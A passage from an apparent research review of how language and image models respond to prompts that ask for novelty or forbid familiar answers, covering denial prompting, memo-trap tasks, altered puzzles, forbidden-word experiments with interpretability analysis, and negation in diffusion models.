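| Brainstorming | 30.3 | 0.498 | 0.616 |
| Written for AI | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.633 |
| TRIZ | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.597 |

Carichon and colleagues conclude that short prompts that plainly ask for unconventional ideas tend to beat more complex ones. Their conclusion holds for prompts based on design thinking and SCAMPER, but one version of TRIZ had the highest average novelty of all 25 prompts. The best prompt written for AI beats it only when each is judged by its top five ideas, and that measure favours long lists because five unusual ideas are easier to find among 24 than among nine. The advantage may still matter to a user who wants a few unusual ideas and doesn't mind reading through the rest.

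The researchers suspect that words such as "wild" and "unconventional" matter more than the method a prompt uses. The most successful brainstorming prompt fits this explanation, because it also asked for "bold, unconventional, even absurd solutions". But the prompts differ in many other ways. A better test would add the same sentence to every method and see whether the differences in results disappear.

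All the gains were modest, perhaps partly because a control prompt already asked for "diverse and creative solutions". The experiment therefore compares a strong request for originality with a milder one, and can't show how much a request changes models' output compared with no request.

Adding surprising adjectives to the brief also led to more novel ideas, and negative ones increased the effect. Models gave less novel answers to classic creativity tasks, including Ward's alien creature. The researchers suggest that the models had seen solutions to these tasks during training. But they analysed the classic tasks without added adjectives and compared them with averages that included briefs with adjectives, so the adjectives could account for some of the difference.

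Even when individual ideas became more novel, the five models' solutions stayed close to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology. This agrees with Wenger and Kenett's result, but the study has no human answers to the same briefs, so it can't show that people would have converged less. No people judged the ideas either. An idea could score well for novelty because it was bizarre, even if nobody could use it.

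### Banning what the model has just used

A general request for originality leaves the model to work out what the usual answer is. Denial prompting instead looks at the model's last answer and bans part of it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, devised it for programming problems. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a program that solves the problem.
2. GPT-4 lists the techniques in that program, such as a loop or recursion (a procedure that calls itself).
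3. The software picks one of these techniques at random and adds a ban on it to the problem.
4. GPT-4 solves the problem again under the ban, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

GPT-4 sees its earlier solutions throughout, so each new attempt can depart from the last.

Lu and colleagues applied the procedure to 199 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. Only 97 reached five bans, because the procedure can run out of new techniques to forbid. As the bans accumulated, GPT-4 used less common and more sophisticated techniques. However, a solution counted as creative only if it was correct, obeyed the bans and used techniques absent from 30 human solutions to the same problem. GPT-4 was the most creative of the models tested but less creative than people. In one published example, its first program was correct but ordinary. After a ban, its program used techniques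 absent from the human solutions but did not meet the other conditions.

Padmakumar and colleagues tried denial prompting on three tasks outside programming, with 250 prompts for each. OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small assistant with published training data, had to finish a children's story, write a line of poetry that followed an instruction, or solve a practical problem with a few household objects. GPT-4o listed concepts from each answer, such as a story's themes or the way a solution used an object, and the researchers banned them in the next prompt. OLMo went through three rounds of this.

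They also tested a request for novelty without any bans. They told the model to be creative, to avoid relying on word sequences from its training data and to think before answering, and they added a page of tips. The model had no way to check which sequences were in its training data. One tip for the stories was to sample at a temperature above zero, a setting the model cannot change. The experiment therefore tests only one rather awkward request, and a simpler one might have worked better.

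| Task and prompt | Quality (0–1) | Six-word sequences absent from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ordinary | 0.852 | 68.0% |
| Stories, request for novelty | 0.780 | 69.4% |
| Stories, denial prompting | 0.738 | 73.0% |
| Poetry, ordinary | 0.617 | 86.6% |
| Poetry, request for novelty | 0.591 | 89.6% |
| Poetry, denial prompting | 0.591 | 89.9% |
| Practical problems, ordinary | 0.620 | 78.1% |
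| Practical problems, request for novelty | 0.548 | 77.4% |
| Practical problems, denial prompting | 0.555 | 78.0% |

On stories and poetry, both methods produced more unseen phrasing but lowered quality. The combined score for unseen phrasing and quality rose slightly. On practical problems, both methods lowered quality without adding any unseen phrasing, and the combined score fell significantly.

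In one failure, the model had to end a line with a rhyme for "bristling", and the request for novelty led it to invent the word "blistling" and explain that this was a creative replacement. In another, when asked how to retrieve a pocket knife from a narrow crevice, it repeated the question and the list of available tools but offered no solution. The longer prompt may simply have confused a small model, and larger models might cope better, so these failures are weak evidence about current assistants.

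Ordinary requests for novelty may also suit stories and poetry better than practical problems, because an unusual solution to a problem such as retrieving a knife still has to work, while a line of poetry can be good even if it is strange.

### Temperature and examples

Padmakumar and colleagues compared these requests with methods that do not ask for originality, such as raising the temperature. The table shows the results for stories from the base version of OLMo-7B.

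| Temperature | Quality (0–1) | Five-word sequences absent from training data | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 29.8% | 0.403 |
| 0.75 | 0.786 | 32.1% | 0.437 |
| 1.0 | 0.766 | 37.4% | 0.477 |
| 1.5 | 0.564 | 47.8% | 0.459 |
| 2.0 | 0.284 | 54.9% | 0.302 |

Raising the temperature from 0.75 to 1.0 gave the stories more unseen phrasing with almost no loss of quality. Above 1.0, quality fell steeply. The best temperature was about 1.5 for poetry and about 0.75 to 1.0 for practical problems.

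The researchers also tried giving the base model five worked examples from the most novel tenth of their collection instead of five random ones. In poetry, the share of unseen six-word sequences rose from 56.9% to 61.4%, and quality rose from 0.394 to 0.409. Both measures also improved on practical problems but barely changed on stories. Unlike the explicit requests, the more novel examples did not reduce quality in poetry or on practical problems. But the gains were small, and the researchers tested the examples on the base model and the requests on the assistant, so the results do not directly compare the two methods.

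The largest improvement came from post-training. On poetry, the quality score rose from 0.394 for the base model to 0.617 for the assistant, and the share of unseen sequences rose from 56.9% to 86.6%. These scores do not compare outputs with one another, so they are compatible with the evidence that post-training makes outputs more alike. The result comes from only one pair of models.

### Models and people compared

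The experiments on models have close parallels in the laboratory studies of people. Some of their failures look very similar, but others do not.

| Situation | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for an alien | 1.93 of 10 features differ from the Earth norm | 2.16 to 6.88 features differ |
| Request for something wildly different from Earth animals | More unusual details, but standard senses, limbs and symmetry as common as before | At least 8.68 of 10 features differ |
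| Broader noun in the request | 75% of "things" still had standard senses and limbs | "Organism" raised the average score from 4.10 to 6.48 |
| Awkward practical constraint | Inventors adapted familiar tools for a user without limbs | High gravity made most models' creatures more Earth-like |
| Examples | People copied features they had been told to avoid | More novel examples slightly raised the novelty of a base model's poetry |
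| Different participants' uses for an object | Variability of 0.738 | Variability of 0.576, even with a strong request |

People and models both rely on familiar features unless they are asked to depart from them, and a practical constraint does not reliably change this. GPT-6 Astra's lanternback, a horse-sized animal with six legs, would fit among the drawings in Ward's experiments. The noun in the request also affects what both invent, although many people kept senses and limbs even when they could invent any kind of "thing".

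People and models differ most in how they respond to an explicit request for originality, but the evidence comes from separate studies. Ward and Sifonis recorded whether people's creatures had standard senses and limbs, while AlienBench counted differences in long written descriptions. Someone who draws a creature has to give it some shape, whereas a model can simply write "it has no fixed form". A fair comparison would give both groups the explicit prompt, ask for descriptions of the same length and score them with the same checklist.

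The evidence for the difference in variety is firmer, because Wenger and Kenett tested models and people in the same study. This difference also affects how to read the many studies in which models outscore people, since a high average score doesn't help much if thousands of users receive the same idea. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, found that models beat the average person in most comparisons on tests of divergent thinking, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. They add that this advantage depends partly on the number of answers and that the best people still do better than models.

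Larger models may not solve this. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026) reports that larger models score higher on word-association and writing tasks, but each increase in size brings a smaller gain. Ministral 3, the smallest model in AlienBench whose size is public, scored highest on the plain request.

Similar output from a person and a model does not show that they used a similar process. Suppose a student and a model both describe a six-legged horse. The student may have started with a horse and changed the number of legs, as in Ward's path-of-least-resistance model. The generative model may have produced the creature without starting from a horse, because six-legged animals are common in stories about other planets.

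People and models may also fail to avoid familiar ideas for different reasons. People have limited attention and can forget where an idea came from. A model can use the whole prompt each time it computes a token, so forgetting is a poor explanation for its failures. Different models may give similar answers for other reasons, such as overlapping training data and similar post-training.

*Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026) argues that humans and models write through fundamentally different mechanisms, since human writers draw on a personal perspective while models depend on predicting which words and ideas go together. But it treats features of the finished text, such as varied vocabulary and complex sentences, as evidence of the mechanism. Two different processes can produce the same vocabulary, so these features can't establish whether the mechanisms differ.

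An experiment could test the process more directly by changing what a model has learned. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on factual descriptions of octopuses and another on stories about six-legged aliens, then ask both to describe an alien creature. If the model starts from Earth animals, as people often seem to, the first copy should describe more creatures with tentacles. If it mainly follows the conventions of science fiction, the octopus training should have little effect and the second copy should describe more creatures with six legs.

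## Experiments that forbid or alter the expected answer

Denial prompting forbids parts of the model's previous answer. Other experiments forbid the familiar answer from the start, or change a well-known question so that the familiar answer is wrong. These experiments are easier to score than tests of novelty, because a scorer can simply check whether a forbidden word appears. They don't measure whether the replacement answer is new.

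### Famous quotations with a new ending

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, including one called memo trap. A typical memo trap prompt is an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model gets the item right if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than the famous ending, "fonder". The task has 936 items, and people agreed with the intended answer on every item in the sample they checked.

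In most families of models, accuracy fell steadily with more training, and GPT-4 scored below chance (50%) and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. A small model may do well on this task only because it barely knows the quotation.

Another winning task asked models to repeat sentences exactly, including any mistakes. Larger models corrected the mistakes more often, and the problem was worse in some models that had been post-trained to follow instructions.

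A weakness of Memo trap is that it tests only the next word. A model that starts with "fonder" could still do what the user asked by continuing with an ending such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy".

Later models can reason before they answer, with mixed effects. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made o3 and o4-mini more accurate on the memo trap task. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when it reasoned at length, but reasoning for even longer did not lower its accuracy further.

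The models in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) had still not fully solved the task in late 2026. The paper changes how the software chooses each token by contrasting the real request with a request for a different ending. This raised accuracy by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 7.4), so the models must have been failing at least that share of items before. Contrasting the real request with a prompt that contained no request raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

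*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) pairs each memo trap prompt with one that asks for a quote but doesn't specify the ending. Comparing a model's answers to the two prompts would measure compliance directly.

The same conflict arises with facts. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final may have memorised Argentina as the champions, which conflicts with a prompt that names a new winner. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models on such conflicts and found that larger models still tended to favour the memorised answer. The effect of post-training differed between model families, and rewording the question could change the result substantially.

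### Well-known puzzles with a changed detail

Altered puzzles test whether a model's answer reflects a change to a familiar question, without any instruction to avoid the famous answer. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed each one just enough to make the answer obvious.

One of the original problems is whether all the chameleons on an island can end up the same colour, if there are 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon ones and any two of different colours both turn the third colour when they meet. They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. None of the starting differences is a multiple of three, so no two counts can ever be equal, but for all the chameleons to match, two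 counts would have to be zero. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so they can all become maroon if each purple chameleon meets a yellow one.

| Model | Original puzzles correct | Altered puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Every model did worse on the easier questions. On 22 of the 97 altered puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer using a solution nearly identical to the original puzzle's. It solved the chameleon puzzle correctly, but by reworking the old proof about remainders instead of noticing that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair up.

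To test whether the familiar wording caused the errors, Malek and colleagues disguised 64 of the altered puzzles. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models in this comparison did better on the disguised versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. Other models had written the first drafts of the disguised versions, so clearer wording could explain some of the gain. Even so, the pattern suggests that the models could often solve the easy problem, but that the familiar wording led them to give the original puzzle's well-known solution.

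*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of error with 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the variations. Prompting models to reason in a structured way helped but did not close the gap.

Models from 2026 still make these errors, some more than others. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

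| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

People often missed the trick in riddles that had one, while 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from answering as if the trick were still there.

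The researchers also tested how well the models had memorised the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of the words of each original and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions while Claude solved only 35%, so something other than memorisation must account for much of the difference between them.

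Two features of the test probably made it harder. Many altered riddles still ended with "How is this possible?", which implies that something needs explaining. People saw the same wording and did better, so the wording can't explain the whole result. The researchers also tested all the models with extended reasoning switched off, and reasoning models had done comparatively well on Malek and colleagues' altered puzzles.

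Newer models have largely mastered ordinary riddles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tests GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, calls plain riddles "the solved genre". But its puzzles are unaltered, and in the earlier studies models could score high on the original puzzles and still score very low on the altered versions.

### How likely the forbidden word was beforehand

A negative instruction, such as "do not use the word Paris", specifies exactly what the model should leave out. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied such instructions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model whose internals can be inspected. The first version of the paper contained errors in how it measured probability and tested the model's internals. Rana corrected them and reran every experiment, and the results below come from those reruns.

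The experiment used 2,500 prompts, each with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". They included idioms, facts, common-sense statements, descriptions of everyday things and surreal scenes. GPT-6 Luna answered each prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word. Qwen then received each prompt in two forms. Both asked for exactly one English word, and one also banned the natural answer.

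Rana used the prompt without the ban to measure the forbidden word's starting probability, which the paper calls semantic pressure and writes as *P*₀. Rana added up the probabilities of the word's different spellings, such as "Paris" and "paris", but excluded longer words that begin with it, such as "Parisian". Rana then drew 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place, for a total of 40,000.

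| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

A curve fitted to all the answers summarises the trend:

probability of breaking the ban = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 *P*₀)

The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. For a word with a pressure of 0.1, the sum in the brackets is −2.674 and the probability is about 6%. For a word with a pressure of 0.95, the sum is −0.328 and the probability is about 42%.

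These figures show how often the ban fails, but compliance is how much the ban reduces the forbidden word's frequency. At a pressure of 0.1, the word would have appeared about 10% of the time without the ban, and the ban lowers that by roughly four percentage points. At a pressure of 0.95, the ban lowers it by about 53 points. The bans that fail most often therefore change the output most. A user who sees "Paris" in four answers out of ten may conclude that the model ignored the instruction, although the word would have appeared in nearly all of them without the ban.

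The curve shows the average failure rate at each pressure, but rates vary widely among prompts with the same pressure.

The task is also unusual because obeying the ban rules out a correct answer. France has only one capital, and the model must reply with one word other than "Paris". Some of the violations at high pressure may reflect this conflict between being right and obeying the ban. A request for a metaphor about time that doesn't mention a river leaves many good answers, so models might break that ban less often even if "river" were just as probable to begin with.

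### What happens inside the network

To see where bans succeed or fail, Rana looked at how the model computes the first token of its answer. The network has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. At each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, such as the words of the ban, and the feed-forward part then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

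Rana first compared how much the ban lowered the forbidden word's probability in successes and in failures. A prompt counted as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the ban contained the word. Among prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 on average in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because the model must have assigned the word a high probability if its most likely answer contained it.

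The logit lens shows where in the network the gap appears. This method converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had a probability close to zero with or without the ban. It emerged between layers 22 and 27. For high-pressure prompts without the ban, the probability of the word's first token reached 0.93 in the success group and 0.94 in the failure group. With the ban, it peaked at around layer 25 in successes and then fell to 0.22, while in failures it kept rising to 0.86.

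Next, Rana divided the final score into the amounts that each part of each layer had contributed. In the last layers, the feed-forward parts pushed the forbidden word's score up and attention pushed it down. These were the contributions at layer 27 for high-pressure prompts under the ban:

| Outcome | Feed-forward | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Failure | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Adding one logit to a token's score multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.7 if the rival's score stays the same. Successes and failures differ by about 2.8 logits in the feed-forward contribution, which would multiply those odds by about 16, and by only 0.4 logits in the attention contribution. Without the ban, the two groups' contributions were nearly identical, so the groups differ in how these layers respond to the instruction.

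These measurements are correlations, so Rana tested for a causal effect with activation patching, which replaces part of one computation with the matching part of another. The model processed a prompt with the ban, but at one layer Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position with its value from the run without the ban. If the forbidden word then became more likely, the original values had carried some of the ban's effect.

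Patching had almost no effect in layers 0 to 17. In successes, it raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 in layers 18 to 25, then by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 result is guaranteed by the method, because nothing after that layer can change the answer, so replacing its output restores the result without the ban. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative, because it shows that most of the suppression was not yet in place at the answer position.

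In failures, patching lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, as if the ban had been making the word more likely. But this result depends on which failures Rana patched, and those were not typical. The 125 patched failures came equally from all five levels of pressure, whereas 438 of the 624 failures in the full experiment were at the highest level, where the ban usually lowered the probability a little.

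Across all the failures, Rana found three patterns:

- in 27%, the ban raised the word's probability;
- in 40%, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough;
- in the remaining 33%, it lowered the probability by 0.1 or less.

Mentioning a word can therefore make a model more likely to say it. But this also happened in 13% of successes, and most failures did not follow this pattern. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this plausible warning sign did not help distinguish the two.

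### Whether bans cause a rebound

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that language models become more likely to produce a word after an instruction not to mention it, a rebound like the one Wegner described in people. Their dataset, ReboundBench, contains about 5,000 prompts built from templates. One consists of a request for text about farm animals and an instruction not to mention sheep, followed by a sentence about cows and pigs. This extra text, which they call a distractor, ranges from zero to 1,024 tokens and can be on the same topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or repetitive.

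After the distractor, the researchers measured the probability that the next word would be "sheep". They calculated rebound as

rebound = log₂(probability of the word after this distractor) − average log₂(probability after the longest distractors)

A positive score means the word is more likely than it is after the longest distractors. Both terms come from prompts that contain the ban, so the score doesn't compare a ban with no ban. If "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 just after the ban and 1 in 8,000 after the longest distractors, that counts as a rebound of three bits. But if the same prompt without the ban gave "sheep" a probability of 1 in 100, the ban would still have made the word ten times less likely.

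Any recently mentioned word might show the same pattern, including "sheep" in the prompt "do mention sheep". A fair test would compare each prompt that bans a word with a neutral prompt of the same length. Mann and colleagues define a score that does this, but they present their rebound results with their other measure. That measure is also defined to average zero when the distracting text is longest, so it can't show whether a rebound is strongest there.

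The study also measures probabilities rather than generated text, as the researchers acknowledge. A model that gives "sheep" a low probability as the next word might still mention sheep later in the passage, and a rise from one tiny probability to another might never affect what a user reads. At least five of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, are base models, so their failures to obey a ban are unsurprising.

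GPT-OSS-20B showed less rebound than the other eight models. Mann and colleagues added up each model's positive rebound over all distractor lengths, and GPT-OSS-20B's totals for the three kinds of distractor were between 0.00 and 0.15, while the other models' totals ranged from 0.21 to 4.35. They suggest that GPT-OSS-20B's training on synthetic data or its architecture may be responsible, but they tested neither explanation. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, because GPT-NeoX-20B is about as large and showed some of the strongest rebound. The score doesn't compare results with and without a ban, so GPT-OSS-20B's low totals don't show that it obeys bans better.

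The researchers looked for a mechanism by switching off attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The attention part of each layer is made up of several heads, and this model has more than 1,000 across its 32 layers. About 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total effect. The heads that most raised the probability of the forbidden word were mainly in layers 12 to 17, and those that most lowered it were mainly in layers 8 to 13.

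This result and Rana's, which points to feed-forward parts in the last few layers, could both be right despite their apparent conflict, because the methods and models differ. Switching off a head shows its total effect, including its effect on later layers. Rana's division of the final score counts only what each part adds directly. A head in the middle of the network could therefore pass on information that a late feed-forward part turns into a higher score.

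Some of the attention heads in Llama may simply copy recent words, whether or not an instruction forbids them. Switching off these heads in prompts that mention sheep without forbidding the word would show whether they have anything to do with negative instructions.

### Bans in generated text

Unlike the white-bear study, *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared what models wrote with and without a list of forbidden words. It used the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using any of the forbidden words on a card, and someone else tries to guess it. Two small models, one of which was GPT-OSS-20B, wrote descriptions for 194 Italian cards under both conditions. A description passed if it didn't contain the answer, any forbidden word, or any word with the same root as a forbidden word.

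| Model | No ban | Ban in the prompt | Software blocks the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% |

Naming the forbidden words greatly reduced their overall use, whereas a general rebound would have increased it. Some individual words may still have become more likely, as they did in Rana's experiment. The models probably complied better here than in that experiment because a description can take many forms.

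By a similar standard, people followed the rules in 82% of their spontaneous descriptions and 98% of their carefully written ones, though there were only about 40 of each. Time to think seemed to help people about as much as reasoning helped GPT-OSS-20B.

However, Candussio and colleagues used a repetition penalty only when the model reasoned. This penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. If it covered the prompt, it would have directly discouraged the forbidden words listed there, so reasoning may account for only part of the rise from 72% to 97%.

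The last column of the table shows the results when software made the forbidden words impossible to write. The remaining failures were mostly descriptions that gave away the answer, which the software did not block. Blocking can also remove far too much. One card's forbidden phrase included the common Italian words "per" and "la", so the stricter version of the software banned 2,171 tokens, including unrelated words that began with the same letters.

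The models were evidently much better at leaving out banned words than at finding good replacements for them, so a description could obey every rule and still be useless. People guessed the right word from only 23% of the descriptions that models wrote when the prompt banned certain words, and from 38% when software blocked those words. When other people had written careful descriptions, they guessed 85% of the words.

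Candussio and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro describe ten words, but reported how well other models guessed the words, not how often the descriptions broke the rules. Evidence on how frontier models respond to bans is therefore mostly indirect. Some of them can still give the familiar answer to an altered riddle, but the riddles contain no instruction about what to avoid.

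### Wording a ban

Rana advises users not to name the forbidden word. The paper suggests writing "do not mention any cities" instead of "do not say Paris", describing the word indirectly, or saying what the answer should contain. Mann and colleagues also propose telling the model what to focus on instead. Neither study tested these alternatives.

Rana's figures suggest that the benefit would be limited. The model failed on 624 of the 2,500 prompts, and the ban raised the word's probability in 170 of those. If a different wording fixed all 170 and changed nothing else, the failure rate would fall from 25% to 18%. But the new wording could also suppress the word less than naming it does. Naming the word raised its probability in only about 16% of the 2,500 prompts, and the Taboo results show how well a plain list of forbidden words can work. The present evidence therefore favours naming the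 specific words to be banned.

The indirect wordings also have problems. A ban on all cities excludes answers the user might have liked, and a clue such as a rhyme for the forbidden word still requires the model to work out what that word is.

Checking the finished answer is more reliable when the ban covers exact words. A simple program can search for "jellyfish", reject any answer that contains it and request another, but it can't recognise a jellyfish described as "a translucent bell with stinging threads". A person or another model has to judge whether an answer breaks a ban on an idea, and the experiments on single words don't show how often models break that kind of ban.

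A successful ban can also lead many users to the same replacement. When the models in Parikh's survey named a condiment other than ketchup, it was nearly always mustard, so banning ketchup would probably make mustard a very common answer. Denial prompting adds further bans, but it could still lead users in separate conversations through the same sequence of alternatives.

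## Tests of image generators

People also ask image generators to leave out or change the obvious, for example by writing "no elephant". Many of these generators are diffusion models, which work on the whole picture at every step, whereas a language model builds a sentence piece by piece. During training, software adds random noise to captioned images, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it, often for dozens of steps. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, which the network uses at every step.

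### How guidance favours recognisable pictures

Most diffusion models strengthen the effect of the prompt with a technique called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had the network estimate the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and combined the results:

guided estimate = (1 + *w*) × ε(*z*, *c*) − *w* × ε(*z*)

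Here *z* is the noisy picture, *c* is the prompt, and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. The formula exaggerates the change that the prompt makes to the estimate, and *w* sets the strength of this guidance. If the estimate for one point in the picture is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, a *w* of 2 gives 0.9.

Roughly speaking, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture by *p*(*c* | *x*)^*w*, where *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that someone who saw only picture *x* would guess the prompt *c*. Suppose that half of a model's pictures of a malamute, a sled dog, are clear portraits and half show a distant dog in a snowstorm. A viewer would guess "malamute" with a probability of 0.9 for the portraits and 0.3 for the snowstorms. A *w* of 1 raises the share of portraits from 50% to 75%, and a *w* of 3 raises it to 96%.

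Guidance therefore favours pictures that are easy to recognise as examples of the prompt, which are not always the most common ones. If "an original painting" has its own recognisable look, guidance should make that look more common too, though Ho and Salimans tested only category labels such as "malamute".

They measured the effect with two scores. The Inception score rises when a classifier recognises the pictures more confidently, and it rose from 54 without guidance to 260 with a *w* of 4. The other score, FID, measures how much a collection of generated pictures differs from a collection of real ones. It improved slightly with very weak guidance, from 1.8 to 1.55, then worsened to 26.2 at a *w* of 4. Lost variety probably explains much of the worsening, but strong guidance also oversaturated the colours, which could raise FID. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025)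 shows the loss of variety more directly with artificial two-dimensional data, where guided samples gathered in the centre of the distribution.

### Negative prompts and written bans

Many programs for diffusion models have a separate box for a negative prompt, which lists things to avoid. The software puts this text, *n*, into the second half of the formula:

guided estimate = (1 + *w*) × ε(*z*, *c*) − *w* × ε(*z*, *n*)

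If *n* is "elephant", each step moves the picture away from elephants. The network doesn't have to process the word "no", because the software does the subtraction.

A user who writes "no elephant" in the main prompt relies on the text encoder instead. The words become part of *c*, and guidance amplifies their effect. If the encoder represents "no elephant" in nearly the same way as "elephant", guidance will make the elephant more prominent.

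The two methods can also work against each other. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 that contain a pink elephant, even though the main prompt said that one could not be seen anywhere and the negative prompt was "A pink elephant". The pictures were selected to show failures, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that someone using a negative prompt should leave the unwanted thing out of the main prompt.

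### How often written bans fail

In *Do not think about pink elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw abstract ideas without a particular object, such as loneliness without a turtle. The pictures left out the object only 24.46% of the time. Adding a dictionary definition of the abstract word raised this to 34.93%, and naming something else to include "instead of" the object raised it to 48.22%.

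Hwang and colleagues did not test prompts that never mentioned the object. But a picture of loneliness would rarely contain a turtle by chance, so banning turtles almost certainly made them much more common. In Rana's experiment on forbidden words, by contrast, the ban usually made the word less likely.

To explain the failures, the researchers examined the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They found that its embedding of a phrase such as "loneliness not turtle" was nearly three times as similar to the sum of the embeddings of the two words as to the difference between them. They argue that attention can't subtract one idea from another because it combines information from different words by averaging. This can't be the whole explanation, because language models also use attention, and those that played Taboo left the forbidden words out of most of their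 descriptions.

Training is a more likely cause. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP a picture and four descriptions to choose from. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it said that something was absent, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Versions of CLIP with up to seven times as many parameters did no better. Fine-tuning on millions of artificial captions that contained negation improved accuracy considerably, which suggests that CLIP's original training had not trained it to handle negation.

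Models that answer questions about pictures also do worse when a question contains a negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 questions and found that as models got larger, performance first fell and then improved. These tests measure how well models understand pictures rather than how well they make them, so a generator could still fail after its text encoder had improved.

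In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one trained to handle negation, and overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two versions also used different guidance strengths, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoder.

### Bans in newer image models

Elfatairy and colleagues tested nine other set-ups, including recent models such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. They compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and required the cup to appear in both cases so that a model could not pass by leaving it out. Accuracy on prompts with a single colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the prompt negated the colour. It fell by 17 percentage points when the prompt negated a material, and barely fell when it negated a distance between objects.

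In 41.5% of the benchmark's failed statements, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden. The researchers did not include a neutral prompt such as "a cup", so the results don't measure compliance. However, few cups would be red if the prompt mentioned no colour, and the models could clearly draw the objects. The low score for negated colours therefore suggests that naming a colour often makes it appear.

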